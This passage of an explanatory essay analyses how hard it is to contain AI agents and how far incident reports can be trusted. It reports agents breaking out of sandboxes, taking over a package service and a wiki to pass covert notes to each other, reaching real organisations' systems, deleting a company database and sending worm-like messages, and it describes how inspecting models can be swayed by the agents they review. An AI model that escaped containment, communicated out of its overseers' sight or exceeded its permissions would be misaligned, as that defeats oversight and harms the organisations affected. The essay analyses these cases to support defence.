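OpenAI had less success restricting its agents. After agents took over the package service, the company took it offline on 5 July, then removed the shared password from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a different way to leave notes. The people in charge of the response had not understood that the agents were using the service to communicate, so they repaired the break-in without trying to stop the notes. This incomplete repair failed, but giving every agent a separate copy of the service might have worked.

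The standard tools may also be weaker than they were. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking ability because it exposes too much code to attack, including the part that runs a display. Like AISI's network tests, this result doesn't cover small enforcers such as seL4.

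Repairs must also keep up with new faults. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes thousands of training environments, some with hundreds of tools, that researchers constantly modify. If 2,000 environments each changed once a week, and one change in 1,000 accidentally opened a route out, engineers would have to find and close two new routes every week. Even if each repair were easy, some route would usually be open.

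Green's objection is strongest where agents have to share information to be useful. He compares a sandbox to a prison with perfect walls and an open front gate, where guards have to inspect all the visitors and packages that come in throughout the day. People can't read that much text, so companies will use other models to inspect it, and will then have to trust those models. An inspecting model also has to read the agent's messages, which gives the agent a chance to influence it. Green cites analysts at the evaluation organisation METR, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the Hugging Face attack and found that the model often adopted the attacking agent's point of view uncritically.

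For agents in training, the case for repair is fairly good, because most of them don't need to hear from one another. Personal agents are harder to isolate, because an email assistant with a private copy of the email system couldn't pass messages between people. The enforcer can still limit what an agent does after reading a message. Under a strict version of FIDES's trusted-action rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's email couldn't send anything without approval, so a worm would stop at the first owner who refused. But the assistant would also need approval for nearly every ordinary reply, and owners who had approved hundreds of replies might approve the worm's messages too.

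### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has a commercial reason to look for such cases. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many agents could have caused damage but didn't, because people rarely report boundaries that hold. The failure rate would be about 2% if the cases came from 10,000 agents, but about 0.002% if they came from 10 million.

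Anthropic has published one of the few incident counts that include the total number of runs reviewed. After OpenAI's incident, it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. Even this rate doesn't measure how often a boundary fails. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, Claude had internet access even though its instructions said that it had none and that everything it could reach was simulated. The total doesn't show how many runs had a working connection. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be one in 100.

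Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before this became public. Accounts of the same incident can also conflict. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS lost all its backups, but Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable and the customer recovered all its data.

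Harm is probably more likely to be disclosed when an agent changes something than when it only observes something. The owner of a deleted database soon notices, but copying data leaves the original in place and may appear in the log only as a permitted request, so the victim may have nothing to report. If most of the incidents in a collection are deletions, companies could therefore get the wrong idea of which permissions to restrict first.

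The incident also doesn't show how often OpenAI's products would behave this way. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the tests to measure what its models could do, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. But the first notes came from training runs in May, before those tests. One agent needed a protein database it couldn't reach, so it left a message asking whether any other agent had the file. It used a shared password that OpenAI had deliberately given its agents.
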